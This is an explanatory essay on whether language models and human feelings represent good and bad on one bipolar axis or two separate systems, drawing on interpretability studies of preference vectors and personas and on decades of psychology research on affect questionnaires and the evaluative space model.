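# One axis or two: how language models represent good and bad in their preferences

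## What do "one axis" and "two systems" mean, for feelings and for language models?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have preferences in at least a behavioural sense, because they choose with some consistency when offered two tasks and told to complete one. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a person's good and bad feelings are two ends of one scale or come from two partly separate systems. The same question applies to whatever inside a language model produces its choices, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to provide relevant evidence.

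In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, choose between pairs of tasks. Its favourites included a comic story set in the world of the television series *Outlander*, while a request for help with deepfake videos of "satisfied customers" ranked near the bottom. The researchers then put a paragraph before each task telling the model to be Damien Kross, a sadist who enjoys suffering for its own sake and finds constructive work disgusting. This roughly reversed the ranking, with many exceptions. Naming three types of renewable energy was now among the least preferred tasks, and the model leaned towards the deepfake scam over the story.

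Nobody retrained the model between the two rankings, so the change needs another explanation. The model may have a single internal measure of how attractive a task is, and the paragraph about Kross changed which tasks score high on it. It may use a separate measure when it plays Kross. Or the ordinary model may have one system that favors stories and another that steers it away from scams, and the role-play weakened the second. All three would produce much the same choices, so researchers also have to examine what happens inside the model.

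### Temperature, or hunger and fatigue

Valence is how good or bad something feels, or how good or bad a mind or a machine represents it as being. Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, use the word for how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. They distinguish this from how stirred up the person is, which they call "activation". Elation is pleasant and energetic, while serenity is pleasant and calm. Distress is unpleasant and energetic, while lethargy is unpleasant and flat. "Activation" also has an unrelated meaning in computing, which comes up below.

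On the bipolar model, good and bad are opposite ends of one dimension, so more of one means less of the other. *The Relationship between Positive Affect and Negative Affect* (2023), a Replication Index blog post by a former emotion researcher, compares them to hot and cold. A single thermometer reading covers both because cold is not a second substance that competes with heat, and bathwater cannot get hotter and colder at the same time.

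The bivariate model has two quantities, positivity and negativity, which can vary separately and can both be high. Hunger and fatigue behave like this. A hiker at the end of the day is both hungry and tired, and dinner removes the hunger but not the fatigue. The two quantities can often rise together, as hunger and fatigue do, as long as knowing one does not determine the other. Replication Index takes an intermediate view, that pleasure and displeasure are neither opposite ends of a single dimension nor independent.

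The models differ on mixed emotions. Defenders of the bipolar view hold that a person cannot feel good and bad at once, while defenders of the bivariate view hold that positive and negative processes can be active together (Moore and Martin, 2022, *Taking Stock and Moving Forward*). The bivariate camp calls this coactivation. The standard example is graduation day. *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo, 2001) found that many students reported both happiness and sadness that day, though what such reports prove is still in dispute.

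### Directions inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the most important of these lists is the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. In Gemma-3-27B, the residual stream has 5,376 numbers per token.

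With those numbers as coordinates, each state of the model is a point in a space of 5,376 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space, and the projection of a state onto the direction is its position along the line. The projection is calculated by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the direction, adding up the products, and dividing by the direction's length. The result is a single number, the state's score.

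Cosine similarity compares two directions. It is +1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposite, or antiparallel. In a space this large, two directions picked at random almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A value near −1 between a direction for "good" and a direction for "bad" therefore needs an explanation, though it could be as simple as a method of finding the directions that forces them apart.

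Researchers can find a direction by subtracting averages. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran several models on short first-person passages about pleasant states such as contentment or unpleasant ones such as dread. They averaged the activations for each group, took the difference, and removed patterns that also vary in neutral text. The result is a single direction with good at one end and bad at the other, so the method assumes one axis from the start.

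The other common way is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict some quantity:

score = **w** · **x** + b

Here **x** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights and b is a constant. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe to predict utilities, which are numbers assigned to options so that the differences between them predict which option the model will choose. The larger the difference, the more reliably the model chooses the option with the higher utility. Gilg and colleagues call their probe's weights **w** the preference vector.

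Utilities have no natural zero. Suppose the story has a utility of 5 and the scam a utility of 1. Subtracting 3 from every task's utility gives the story 2 and the scam −2, but leaves every predicted choice the same. A low or negative utility alone therefore can't show whether the scam repels the model or only attracts it less than the story does. Finding a negative side to preference requires further evidence of where zero lies.

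A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its behavior changes. If shifting a task's activations along the preference vector makes the model choose that task, the direction has some causal effect on choice.

With these tools, we can apply the psychologists' two models to language models fairly directly. The figures below are invented, and "two systems" here means two scores that the language model can set separately.

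| Task | Score on one axis | Scores in two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Write a comic story | +4 | positive 4, negative 0 |
| Write a scam advertisement | −4 | positive 0, negative 4 |
| Put a list in alphabetical order | 0 | positive 0, negative 0 |
| Write a very funny sketch that humiliates a real person | 0 | positive 4, negative 4 |

The two accounts treat the story and the scam alike but differ on the last two rows. A model with one axis gives the dull task and the funny, cruel one the same value. A model with two systems represents the dull task as neither good nor bad and the funny, cruel one as both, even if it chooses between them at random.

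A preference vector that predicts preferences well is therefore weaker evidence for one axis than it looks. Any direction gives a signed score, whether one system or two produced it. Similarly, a firm's profit is a single number that predicts a good deal about whether the firm survives, but it combines two separate quantities, revenues and costs.

Published results give some support to both views. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that when models were rewarded and punished in a maze with no emotional content, the directions for reward and punishment were nearly opposite, as expected if good and bad share one axis. But *Negative Before Positive* found that models process bad outcomes in early layers and good outcomes in middle-to-late layers, which is hard to reconcile with a simple single axis.

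### The Assistant and other characters

Damien Kross is a persona, a character that a model plays. On a now common view, the polite helper that users normally meet is also a persona. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the reasoning in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, developers train a network to predict how documents continue. Documents are full of people, real and fictional, so the network learns to simulate many characters. In post-training, developers train the network further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. This refines the Assistant character and makes it the default. Gilg and colleagues therefore take the Assistant to be whatever answers when the prompt describes no character.

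If the Assistant is one character among many, it would be efficient for a model to use the same internal representations for all of them. Marks and colleagues cite several findings of such reuse for traits like sycophancy and sarcasm. Whether models also reuse representations for preferences is a separate question, and the hard case is an inverted persona, a character like Kross whose preferences oppose the Assistant's.

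*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses "axis" in a different sense. It links the default character to a direction in activation space and finds that certain prompts, and even the ordinary drift of some conversations, can push a model away from the Assistant end. This direction measures how much the current character resembles the Assistant, not how good or bad something is. A model could in principle move far along it without changing what it prefers.

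### Representing good and bad without feeling it

Words like "valence" and "preference" come from the study of creatures that feel, and they carry associations with feeling. Gilg and colleagues use a narrower notion. A model may represent an ice cream as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation of how favourable the ice cream is to the model in its current context. A model can hold such evaluations and act on them whether or not it experiences anything.

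Some psychologists doubt even this limited comparison with emotion. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in one of its models and described the model as having "functional emotions". In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reply that a consistent vector for fear looks more like a learned representation of the concept of fear than like the state itself. Without requiring consciousness, they look for the effects fear has on an animal, such as narrower attention and faster decisions, and they see nothing comparable in the model.

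The objection is stronger against a direction that tracks emotional language than against one that moves the model's own choices. But even a direction that moves choices doesn't establish that the model has feelings. Gilg and colleagues note that some theories of consciousness treat evaluative representations as necessary but not sufficient for experiences that feel good or bad, and they decline to conclude that models have such experiences. Berg and Kaiser find that injecting "good" and "bad" patterns shifts a model's later choices, but they also call it unclear whether any experience accompanies those patterns. The question of one axis or two is therefore about how a model is organised, and answering it would not settle whether the model feels anything.

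### Three questions to keep apart

If preference has one axis, a single signed number for each task, high for attractive tasks and low for unattractive ones, captures what the model uses to choose. If it has two systems, the model represents what counts for a task separately from what counts against it, and both can be large at once.

Harm avoidance is a model's tendency to disprefer, flag or refuse harmful tasks, and it may or may not be the negative part of that quantity. Harmful tasks are at the bottom of the Assistant's preference ranking, but a task doesn't have to be harmful to rank low. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to be a mathematician with no patience for creative writing, the lowest-ranked tasks included writing a scene for a romantic comedy and a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends. A scam may rank low for the Assistant for the same sort of reason, only a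 stronger one. Or a separate mechanism may detect harm and block the task whatever its preference score.

An inverted persona such as Kross might use the same direction as the Assistant, with harmful and benign tasks trading places so that his favourite tasks score high. He might instead have a direction of his own. The model might also keep computing the Assistant's evaluations, with the scam still scoring low, while something else determines the choice. The two personas can also share a direction only partly.

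These questions can have different answers. A diner may rank every dish on a menu from best to worst and still send one back because of a peanut allergy. Similarly, a model could have a single scale of preference and a refusal mechanism that doesn't depend on it. Even if the Assistant has separate positive and negative systems, a sadistic persona could reuse both, with cruelty now activating the positive one and kindness the negative one. Or the Assistant and the sadist could each have a single axis, with the two axes at right angles. If we found that Kross's favourites score high on the Assistant's direction, we would therefore learn a good deal about how characters share representations, but very little about whether a positive and a negative system produce the score.

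## Are good and bad feelings opposites when people report them?

Psychologists first used questionnaires to study whether good and bad feelings lie on one axis or two. In the 1960s Norman Bradburn of the National Opinion Research Center, an American survey institute, set out to measure happiness in the general population. According to Barrett and Russell, he expected good and bad feelings to be opposites. Instead, how much good feeling people reported barely predicted how much bad feeling they reported. *The Structure of Psychological Well-Being* (Bradburn, 1969) describes well-being as the result of "two almost completely unrelated dimensions" of feeling.

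Bradburn's questionnaire, which the World Database of Happiness reproduces, has ten yes-or-no questions about the past few weeks. Five ask about good feelings, such as whether you ever felt "on top of the world" or proud because someone had complimented you. The other five ask about bad ones, such as boredom, loneliness, or being upset because someone had criticized you. Bradburn counted the yes answers for good and bad feelings separately, then subtracted the bad count from the good to get a single "affect balance" between −5 and +5. ("Affect" is psychologists' term for feelings, moods and emotions.)

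People can answer yes to "did you ever" questions about both good and bad feelings, just as a town can have a frost and a heatwave in the same month even though temperature has only one axis. *On the independence of positive and negative affect* (Warr, Barter and Brownbridge, 1983) offers a similar explanation, that the number of good episodes in people's lives is generally unrelated to the number of bad ones. When Warr and his colleagues asked instead what proportion of the time people had felt each way, the positive and negative answers were highly correlated, which makes sense because more time in a good mood leaves less time for a bad one. Bradburn's result is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone feels good and bad at the same moment.

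### Twenty words from half a circle

Bradburn's scales were also unreliable. Reliability measures how consistently people answer the items in a scale, from 0 to 1, and his two scales scored only 0.54 and 0.52. Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988) set out to improve on such scales in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*. Their questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), became the standard in the field.

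Watson and colleagues started from 60 mood words and the results of earlier factor analyses. Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many answers. A word's "loading" is how strongly it goes with a factor. The researchers kept words that loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and less than 0.25 on the other, then dropped "delighted" and "healthy" because these still had relatively high loadings on the negative factor. The final ten positive words include "excited", "alert" and "proud", and the ten negative ones include "scared", "guilty" and "jittery".

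The new scales were reliable, at 0.84 to 0.90, and still nearly independent. The correlation between them stayed between −0.12 and −0.23 whether students rated their mood at that moment, over the past few weeks or in general. A correlation of −1 would mean the scales were perfect opposites, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

This is weaker support for two systems than it seems, because the list leaves out both "happy" and "sad". In 1980 James Russell had proposed that feelings lie around a circle, the "circumplex". Its horizontal axis is valence and its vertical axis is arousal, which Barrett and Russell call "activation". Excitement is at the upper right, calm at the lower right, distress at the upper left and lethargy at the lower left. The PANAS words come almost entirely from the upper half, so its positive scale measures pleasant feelings with high arousal and its negative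 scale mostly measures unpleasant feelings with high arousal.

Some short algebra shows what follows. Let *x* be valence and *y* arousal, each scaled to have a variance of 1. If the positive scale measures *x* + *y* and the negative scale measures −*x* + *y*, then

cov(*x* + *y*, −*x* + *y*) = var(*y*) − var(*x*) = 1 − 1 = 0

The scales for good and bad feelings are uncorrelated, even though pleasant and unpleasant are defined as exact opposites. A good mood raises the good-feelings scale and lowers the bad-feelings scale, but being stirred up raises both, and the two effects on the correlation cancel out.

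Many psychologists have missed this. *There is no happiness in positive affect* (2024) reviewed 135 research articles, of which 57 used the PANAS or relied on Watson's work. Thirty of the 57 used "positive affect" to mean pleasant feelings in general, or "negative affect" to mean unpleasant feelings in general, including calm or sad states that belong elsewhere in the model. Of the 27 articles that cited Watson, 19 made this mistake. The review concludes that the PANAS cannot test whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings are independent, because its makers chose the words to keep the two scales uncorrelated. I think that is right, and it removes what looked like the best evidence for independence.

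### Noise and reporting habits

Even when the words are opposites, like "happy" and "sad", people's separate ratings of them often show only a modest negative correlation, partly because of measurement error.

Random error pulls every correlation towards zero. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

Bradburn's reliabilities were 0.54 and 0.52, and the square root of their product is about 0.53, so perfect opposites measured this way would correlate at about −0.53, not −1. Some people also circle high numbers whatever the question. This systematic error raises their "happy" and "sad" scores together, which hides a negative relation.

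In 1993, Green, Goldman and Salovey asked people about the same feelings in several formats and estimated how strongly the feelings would correlate without measurement error. Barrett and Russell report that in one of these studies, the correction changed the correlation between happiness and sadness from −0.25 to −0.84. Barrett and Russell then ran three studies with 129, 225 and 316 students, using words that were real opposites and covered both high and low arousal. The corrected correlations between pleasant and unpleasant feelings were −0.92, −0.93 and −0.93.

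This correction does not turn every pair of scales into opposites. Similar corrections to the PANAS scales gave estimated correlations between −0.43 and −0.58. The choice of words therefore still matters after researchers correct for error. But the PANAS scales are not independent either, even if the raw figures suggest they are.

### How one axis produces a correlation of −0.47

In *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, Russell and Carroll (1999) argue that "happy" and "sad" need not correlate at −1, even if the words are true opposites and nobody makes any errors. They also argue that most earlier tests had assumed they would.

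The rating scales people are given make it hard to tell whether good and bad feelings are opposites. A bipolar scale runs from very sad through neutral to very happy. A unipolar scale measures only happiness, from "not at all" upwards, and a second one measures sadness. Someone who is miserable and someone who feels nothing in particular both put zero for "happy", because that scale leaves out the sad half of the axis.

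Let *Z* be a person's true valence, a single number that follows the standard normal bell curve, with neutral at zero. The two answers are

happy = max(*Z*, 0)  and  sad = max(−*Z*, 0)

A person with *Z* = 1.5 reports 1.5 for happy and 0 for sad, and a person with *Z* = −1.5 reports the reverse. The correlation follows in a few steps:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each answer | 1/√(2π) | 0.399 |
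| Mean square of each answer | half the mean square of *Z* | 0.5 |
| Variance of each answer | 0.5 − 1/(2π) | 0.341 |
| Mean of happy × sad | one of the two is always zero | 0 |
| Covariance | 0 − 1/(2π) | −0.159 |
| Correlation | −0.159 / 0.341 = −1/(π − 1) | −0.467 |

This example has only one axis and no error, yet the correlation is less than half as strong as one would naively expect. Plotted against each other, the answers form an L, with happy people along one arm and sad people along the other. The L shape weakens the correlation because a correlation coefficient measures how close the points come to a straight line.

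The figure of −0.467 depends on the average person being exactly neutral. If the average mood is one standard deviation above neutral, the same calculation gives about −0.40. If each scale also has a reliability of 0.6, which is an ordinary amount of measurement error, the observed correlation would be about −0.24. A single axis can therefore produce a correlation that looks like near-independence.

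Replying to critics in *The Phoenix of Bipolarity*, Russell and Carroll (1999) point out that earlier researchers were in an impossible position. They needed unipolar scales to test whether feelings are bipolar, because a bipolar scale assumes the answer, but unipolar scales make a correlation of −1 between opposite feelings unreachable. Factor analysis doesn't help, because it finds two factors in such data even when there is only one dimension. In *The psychometrics of a bipolar valence activation model of self-reported affect*, Carroll (2000) compared happy and sad with hot and cold, a pair that hardly anyone would call two dimensions, and found that the bipolar model fit both pairs well.

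Yik (2007), in *Culture, gender, and the bipolarity of momentary affect*, turns the argument into a rule of thumb that any observed correlation between −0.47 and −1 is highly consistent with bipolarity. The rule is reasonable but limited, because two separate systems that partly suppress each other could also produce a correlation of −0.6. The L shape is a better test, because if good and bad feelings lie on one axis, people can't score high on both scales at once.

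The same arithmetic would apply if someone asked a language model to rate how good each of a thousand tasks is, and then how bad each is, with both scales starting at "not at all". A correlation of −0.47 between the two sets of ratings would not be evidence that the model has separate systems for good and bad.

### What the two camps agreed on

Watson and Tellegen (1999), in *Issues in the dimensional structure of affect*, accepted that unipolar scales can hide opposites but thought Russell and Carroll had overstated the problem. They said bipolarity is evident even in raw answers on unipolar scales, citing correlations between −0.53 and −0.78 for feelings of opposite valence. They saw no need to switch to bipolar scales, since statistical methods can deal with the cut-off. They also saw no evidence that people's ratings of their general mood are less valid than other long-term measures.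 They found that the circle fit the data poorly and preferred a hierarchy with a single happy-unhappy dimension at the top.

This was an odd reply from Watson and Tellegen, who were widely seen as the leading defenders of independence, so Russell and Carroll wrote to ask what they had meant. Watson and Tellegen answered that they had never held that apparent opposites are independent, and had called only the two high-arousal scales independent. Russell and Carroll were polite but clearly not quite convinced, and they quoted a 1997 article in which Watson and Clark called variations in positive and negative mood "largely independent of one another".

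Russell and Carroll replied that respondents may not treat a scale that looks unipolar as unipolar. If a question about excitement starts at zero, one respondent may take zero to mean calm, another depressed, and a third simply not excited. Watson and Tellegen's own analysis had shown that people treated the same format as bipolar for "happy" and unipolar for "sad". This use of scales as bipolar would also explain how Watson and Tellegen could find correlations stronger than −0.467. A single axis centered on neutral could not have produced them if respondents had used strictly unipolar scales.

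By the end of 1999 the two camps agreed on most of the important points. They agreed that pleasant and unpleasant feelings, when people report them, are opposite ends of one dimension, and that describing affect as a whole requires at least two dimensions. Watson and Tellegen also renamed their scales "positive activation" and "negative activation" to make clear that both include arousal. Green and Salovey, who had been arguing with the same opponents, accepted largely the same points in *In What Sense are Positive and Negative Affect Independent?* (1999).

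They also agreed that the two pairs of axes describe the same space. Russell's axes are valence and arousal. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives Watson and Tellegen's axes, one running from excited to sluggish and the other from distressed to relaxed. Barrett and Russell tested this on their 316 students. Valence and arousal together accounted for 81% and 90% of the variance in the two rotated dimensions. In the reverse analysis, the rotated dimensions accounted for 87% of the variance in valence and 82% in arousal. The fit was about equally good in both directions, so the statistics could not show which pair of axes is the real one.

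The same choice arises on a map, where we can give a ship's position as distances north and east or as distances north-east and north-west, and both describe the same place. If the brain has separate machinery for excitement and for distress, Watson and Tellegen's axes would have a better claim to be basic, but Russell and Carroll say explicitly that self-reports can't establish this. Being able to draw a good-bad axis through a space of moods or of a language model's activations doesn't show that the underlying machinery is built around that axis.

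### Happy, sad and sleepy

Not everyone agreed, and Replication Index still calls the controversy unresolved. Rafaeli and Revelle (2006), in *A premature consensus*, challenged the one pair of feelings that both camps had accepted as opposites. In mood questionnaires from 3,896 students, "happy" and "sad" correlated at only −0.23.

That figure alone is weak evidence, for the reasons above. Rafaeli and Revelle make a better argument by comparing words within the same data. If "sad" is the opposite of "happy", no other word should have a stronger negative correlation with "happy". But 15 words did, 12 of them significantly so. When Rafaeli and Revelle placed all the words in a two-dimensional space, where true opposites would be 180 degrees apart, "happy" and "sad" were 120 degrees apart. "Active" and "inactive" were 186 degrees apart. The words most nearly opposite to "happy" were "sleepy"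 and "drowsy".

Few students in a psychology class are sad at any given moment, so most put zero for "sad", and such lopsided answers weaken correlations. Rafaeli and Revelle partly addressed this problem by simulating lopsided data and finding that factor analysis still recovered the right positions. But they concede that more stressed participants might have given less lopsided answers to the tense and unpleasant items.

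Rafaeli and Revelle's corrected correlation for clusters of positive and negative words, −0.36, is still much weaker than Barrett and Russell's −0.93. The scales may explain some of the gap. Barrett and Russell had students rate adjectives and also agree or disagree with statements about their mood, and students who strongly disagree that they are happy can easily mean that they are sad. Rafaeli and Revelle's scale ran from "not at all" to "very much", so a low rating for happiness is less likely to mean sadness.

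Rafaeli and Revelle also showed students one of four nine-minute film clips: the liberation of Nazi concentration camps, the horror film *Halloween*, animals grazing, or the comedy *Parenthood*. In the first of two experiments, students who watched *Halloween* were less happy than those who watched the animals but no sadder. A single axis could produce the same result. If a mood falls from +2 to +0.5, the "happy" score drops and the "sad" score stays at zero, as the L shape predicts. So I don't think the result is a sign that the two feelings are separable, though the researchers take it as one. The second experiment is harder to explain with one axis, because *Halloween* seemed to lower both scores, which would mean that the film brought people's moods closer to neutral. But the drop in happiness in that experiment was only a trend.

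### Adding and subtracting the two answers

Researchers who collect separate ratings for good and bad feelings can combine them in two ways. In the model with one axis, subtracting the sad rating from the happy rating gives the original valence, whose sign shows whether the feeling is good or bad: happy − sad = *Z*. Adding the two ratings gives the feeling's strength, measured as distance from neutral: happy + sad = |*Z*|.

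In *How Are You Feeling?*, Kron, Goldstein and colleagues (2013) compared two ways of rating feelings. When people rated valence on one bipolar scale, it was largely separable from arousal, as Russell's circle predicts. When they rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings on two unipolar scales, the sum of the two ratings was equivalent to their reported arousal and to its bodily signs. Kron and colleagues suspect that the separation of valence from arousal has less to do with emotional experience than with how psychologists measure it.

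If so, the two approaches are once again rotations of each other. Valence is the difference between positivity and negativity, and arousal is their sum, so each pair can be calculated from the other. But a researcher who keeps only the difference, by asking only "how good or bad is this?", will miss any mixed feelings. A boring task and the funny, cruel sketch from the earlier example both have a difference of zero, while their sums are 0 and 8.

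Mattek, Wolford and Whalen (2017), in *A Mathematical Model Captures the Structure of Subjective Affect*, model feelings as a triangle rather than as one axis or two. Feelings can be more or less ambiguous in valence, and the range of ambiguity shrinks as arousal falls. A triangle makes sense given how people's ratings of good and bad feelings combine. If the two ratings add up to 0, the difference between them must be 0, but if they add up to 8, the difference can be anything from −8 to +8, with clear feelings at the edges and mixed ones in the middle. The model raised the share of variance explained in people's ratings from about 60% to over 90% without extra parameters.

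However, arousal is probably not just the sum of good and bad feelings, since a person can feel intensely calm. If arousal were simply the strength of a good or bad feeling, plotting it against valence would give a sharp V. In *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013) examined eight data sets with between 80 and 1,417 participants. They found only a weak V on average, with large differences between individuals.

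### The same person on different days

The bipolar model is a claim about what one person feels at one moment, but many of these correlations compare different people. People who are expressive about everything will score high on both scales and reserved people will score low on both, whether or not feeling joy keeps them from feeling sorrow at the same time. A more direct test is to question the same person repeatedly, for instance by phone several times a day, and correlate that person's answers over time.

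Russell and Carroll's prediction also applies to this design, so even a person with one perfect axis would show a correlation of about −0.467 on strictly unipolar scales. But if researchers average each person's ratings over a month and then compare people, any correlation is compatible with bipolarity. Rafaeli and Revelle add that the structure of affect differs between participants, so there may be no single answer for everybody.

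*Measurement of within person affect variation* (Brose and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research published in the journal *Emotion* since 2005 and found no consensus on how to measure changes in one person's feelings. Some researchers used scales that had been validated only by comparing people with one another. This is risky with a scale like the PANAS, whose makers chose words that keep good and bad feelings separate. If a diary study using the PANAS finds only a weak correlation between good and bad feelings, the choice of words could be the reason.

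## Can separate good and bad processes lie beneath a single scale?

Good and bad feelings may come from two separate processes even if people's reports of them fall along one line. One process could tally what is good about a situation and the other what is bad, while people are mostly aware of the balance between the two. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed a theory like this, the evaluative space model, in 1994. They designed it for attitudes, and Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999) extended it to feelings and actions in general in *The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components*.

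### Two quantities and a subtraction

In the model, the good features of a stimulus produce positivity, a pull towards it, and the bad features produce negativity, a push away from it. Each process has its own activation function, which converts an amount of input into an amount of output. Both functions probably flatten at high inputs, since a tenth sweet adds less positivity than the first, but straight lines are a fair approximation for the mild stimuli used in psychology laboratories.

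The two functions differ in two ways. With no input at all, positivity is somewhat higher than negativity, which Cacioppo and colleagues call the positivity offset. Each extra unit of input also raises negativity by more than it raises positivity, which they call the negativity bias. The last step is a subtraction, which gives a net inclination to approach or withdraw. With invented numbers, where *g* is the good input and *b* the bad:

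positivity = 1 + *g*

negativity = 2*b*

inclination = positivity − negativity = 1 + *g* − 2*b*

| Stimulus | Good input | Bad input | Positivity | Negativity | Inclination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar pebble | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A slice of cake | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| A wasp | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| The cake with the wasp on it | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | +1 |

If positivity is plotted on the horizontal axis and negativity on the vertical, these four stimuli form the corners of a rectangle. The pebble and the wasp-topped cake are at opposite corners but have the same inclination. In the model, the pebble is a case of indifference and the cake a case of ambivalence, but the last column alone doesn't distinguish them.

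Together, the offset and the bias predict that an animal will approach a stimulus when the good and bad in it are both weak, and retreat when both are strong. If a stimulus has equal amounts *x* of good and bad, the inclination is 1 + *x* − 2*x*, or 1 − *x*, which is positive when *x* is below 1 and negative when it is above 1. Cacioppo and colleagues think evolution favored this combination of offset and bias because an animal with no pull towards neutral things would never explore, and because an injury is harder to reverse than a missed meal.

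There is decent evidence for both asymmetries. Ito, Cacioppo and Lang had people rate 472 photographs for positivity, negativity and arousal, and used arousal as the measure of input. The positivity line started higher and the negativity line was steeper. *Expanding the positivity offset theory of anhedonia to the psychosis continuum* (2022) found the same two effects, with positivity at 5.29 and negativity at 2.89 when arousal was zero. Neal Miller had seen something similar in the 1950s in rats that ran down an alley towards both food and electric shocks. As the rats got closer to the end of the alley, their tendency to avoid it grew more steeply than their tendency to approach it.

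A single system can also produce an asymmetry between good and bad. Cacioppo and colleagues count loss aversion as an example of the negativity bias, because Kahneman and Tversky found that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Kahneman and Tversky themselves explained this with a single value curve that is steeper for losses. A single axis can also have a resting point slightly above neutral. To show that there are two quantities, researchers have to find cases where one changes without the other, or where both are high.

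### Nine possible changes

Each process can rise, fall or stay the same when a stimulus appears, which gives nine combinations:

| | Negativity falls | Negativity stays the same | Negativity rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positivity rises** | reciprocal | uncoupled | coactive |
| **Positivity stays the same** | uncoupled | no change | uncoupled |
| **Positivity falls** | coinhibited | uncoupled | reciprocal |

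If the two processes always moved in opposite directions, only the combinations on the diagonal from top left to bottom right would occur. The bipolar model is therefore a special case of the evaluative space model. Cacioppo and colleagues accept that it is also the usual case, and claim only that the other combinations also occur. Reciprocal changes occurred for the vast majority of the photographs and in most of the people who rated them.

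Some of their evidence for this is weak. Goldstein and Strube measured students' feelings at the start and end of class. After getting exam results, students with above-average scores felt more positive but no less negative, and students with below-average scores felt more negative but no less positive. As with the *Halloween* clip, one axis could explain much of this if the students arrived in a neutral mood. It is a poorer explanation for any low scorers who arrived happy, since a single axis predicts that their positive feelings would have dropped.

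Nelson's study is better because it allowed for the errors that similar question formats introduce. Two separate factors fit non-poor students' feelings about the poor significantly better than one axis did, but one axis was enough for students' feelings about African Americans. This suggests that whether feelings look bipolar depends partly on what they are about.

### Limp arms and stiff arms

An animal can't walk towards a water hole and away from it at the same time, so its behavior has to fall somewhere on a line from approach to withdrawal, whatever happens in its brain. Cacioppo and colleagues compare this to the muscles of the arm. The biceps bends the forearm and the triceps straightens it, so the forearm's position is a single quantity. In a simple reflex, the spinal cord responds to pain by contracting the muscles that pull the hand away and relaxing the ones that oppose them.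 But higher parts of the brain control the two muscles separately and can contract both, which is how people stiffen an arm. A limp arm and a stiff arm can be at the same angle, just as the pebble and the wasp-topped cake have the same inclination.

*Levels of Valence* (2013) describes a similar arrangement with more parts, in which many small evaluations of an event combine into one overall valence that guides choice. A language model choosing between two tasks is in the same position as the animal at the water hole. Its choices will fit a single ranking fairly well even if it first weighs attractions and drawbacks separately.

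The arm shows that such an arrangement is possible, but not that feelings work this way. Better evidence comes from animals. Rats lick and swallow when they taste sugar, and gape and reject when they taste bitter quinine. Berridge and Grill found that a mixture made rats perform both reflexes vigorously, in rapid alternation. If a single axis controlled both, the mixture should have weakened both. Some drugs also affect only one side. Morphine made animals tolerate more unpleasant brain stimulation before escaping, but didn't change how much they worked for pleasant stimulation.

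Kelsey and Arnold found that damage to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, disrupted the pleasant effects of opiates but not the unpleasant effects of withdrawal. Damage to the amygdala, a region better known for its role in fear, disrupted the unpleasant effects but not the pleasant ones. This is strong evidence that pleasant and unpleasant effects have partly separate sources. It is weaker evidence about later stages, because both sources could still feed a single signed value, as they eventually do in the evaluative space model.

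Defenders of the bipolar view can accept much of this. According to Larsen and colleagues, Russell and Barrett separate a person's reactions to a particular thing from the person's overall emotional state. They allow that the reactions can be bivariate but maintain that nobody is happy and sad at once. A language model's preferences among tasks are more like reactions to things than like a mood, so even the bipolar view allows for two systems behind those preferences.

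### Happy and sad outside the cinema

Larsen and colleagues looked for coactivation by surveying people at emotionally complicated moments. One group was leaving an Ohio cinema after watching *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy about a father who hides the truth from his son in a concentration camp. The other groups were first-year students handing in their dormitory keys and new graduates returning their caps and gowns. The researchers compared these groups with different people surveyed before the film or on ordinary days.

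The survey used a format that Carroll and Russell, who defend the bipolar view, had developed to avoid ambiguous scales. Participants first answered yes or no to "Do you feel happy?", and only those who answered yes rated how happy they were. The questions about sadness worked the same way.

| Setting | People | Both happy and sad, comparison group | Both happy and sad, emotional moment |
|---|---|---|---|
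| *Life Is Beautiful* | 177 | 10% | 44% |
| Moving out of a dormitory | 192 | 16% | 54% |
| Graduation | 115 | 20% | 50% |

The increase doesn't seem to come from people saying yes to everything or answering carelessly. If it did, people should also have become more likely to report other pairs of opposites, such as calm and tense, and they didn't. On moving day, the share who felt both relaxed and stressed fell from 38% to 20%.

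Other results fit less well. Very few people felt both pleased and displeased after the film, though those words are close in meaning to "happy" and "sad". Larsen and colleagues suggest that people used them to rate the film itself, which is plausible but also a convenient way to account for a result that doesn't fit. Students who had just moved out also didn't describe themselves as more "bittersweet" than students on an ordinary day, possibly because some didn't know the word. In a follow-up, 24% of first-year students at the same university defined it incorrectly, compared with 7% of final-year students at the University of Chicago, where the graduates did report feeling more bittersweet.

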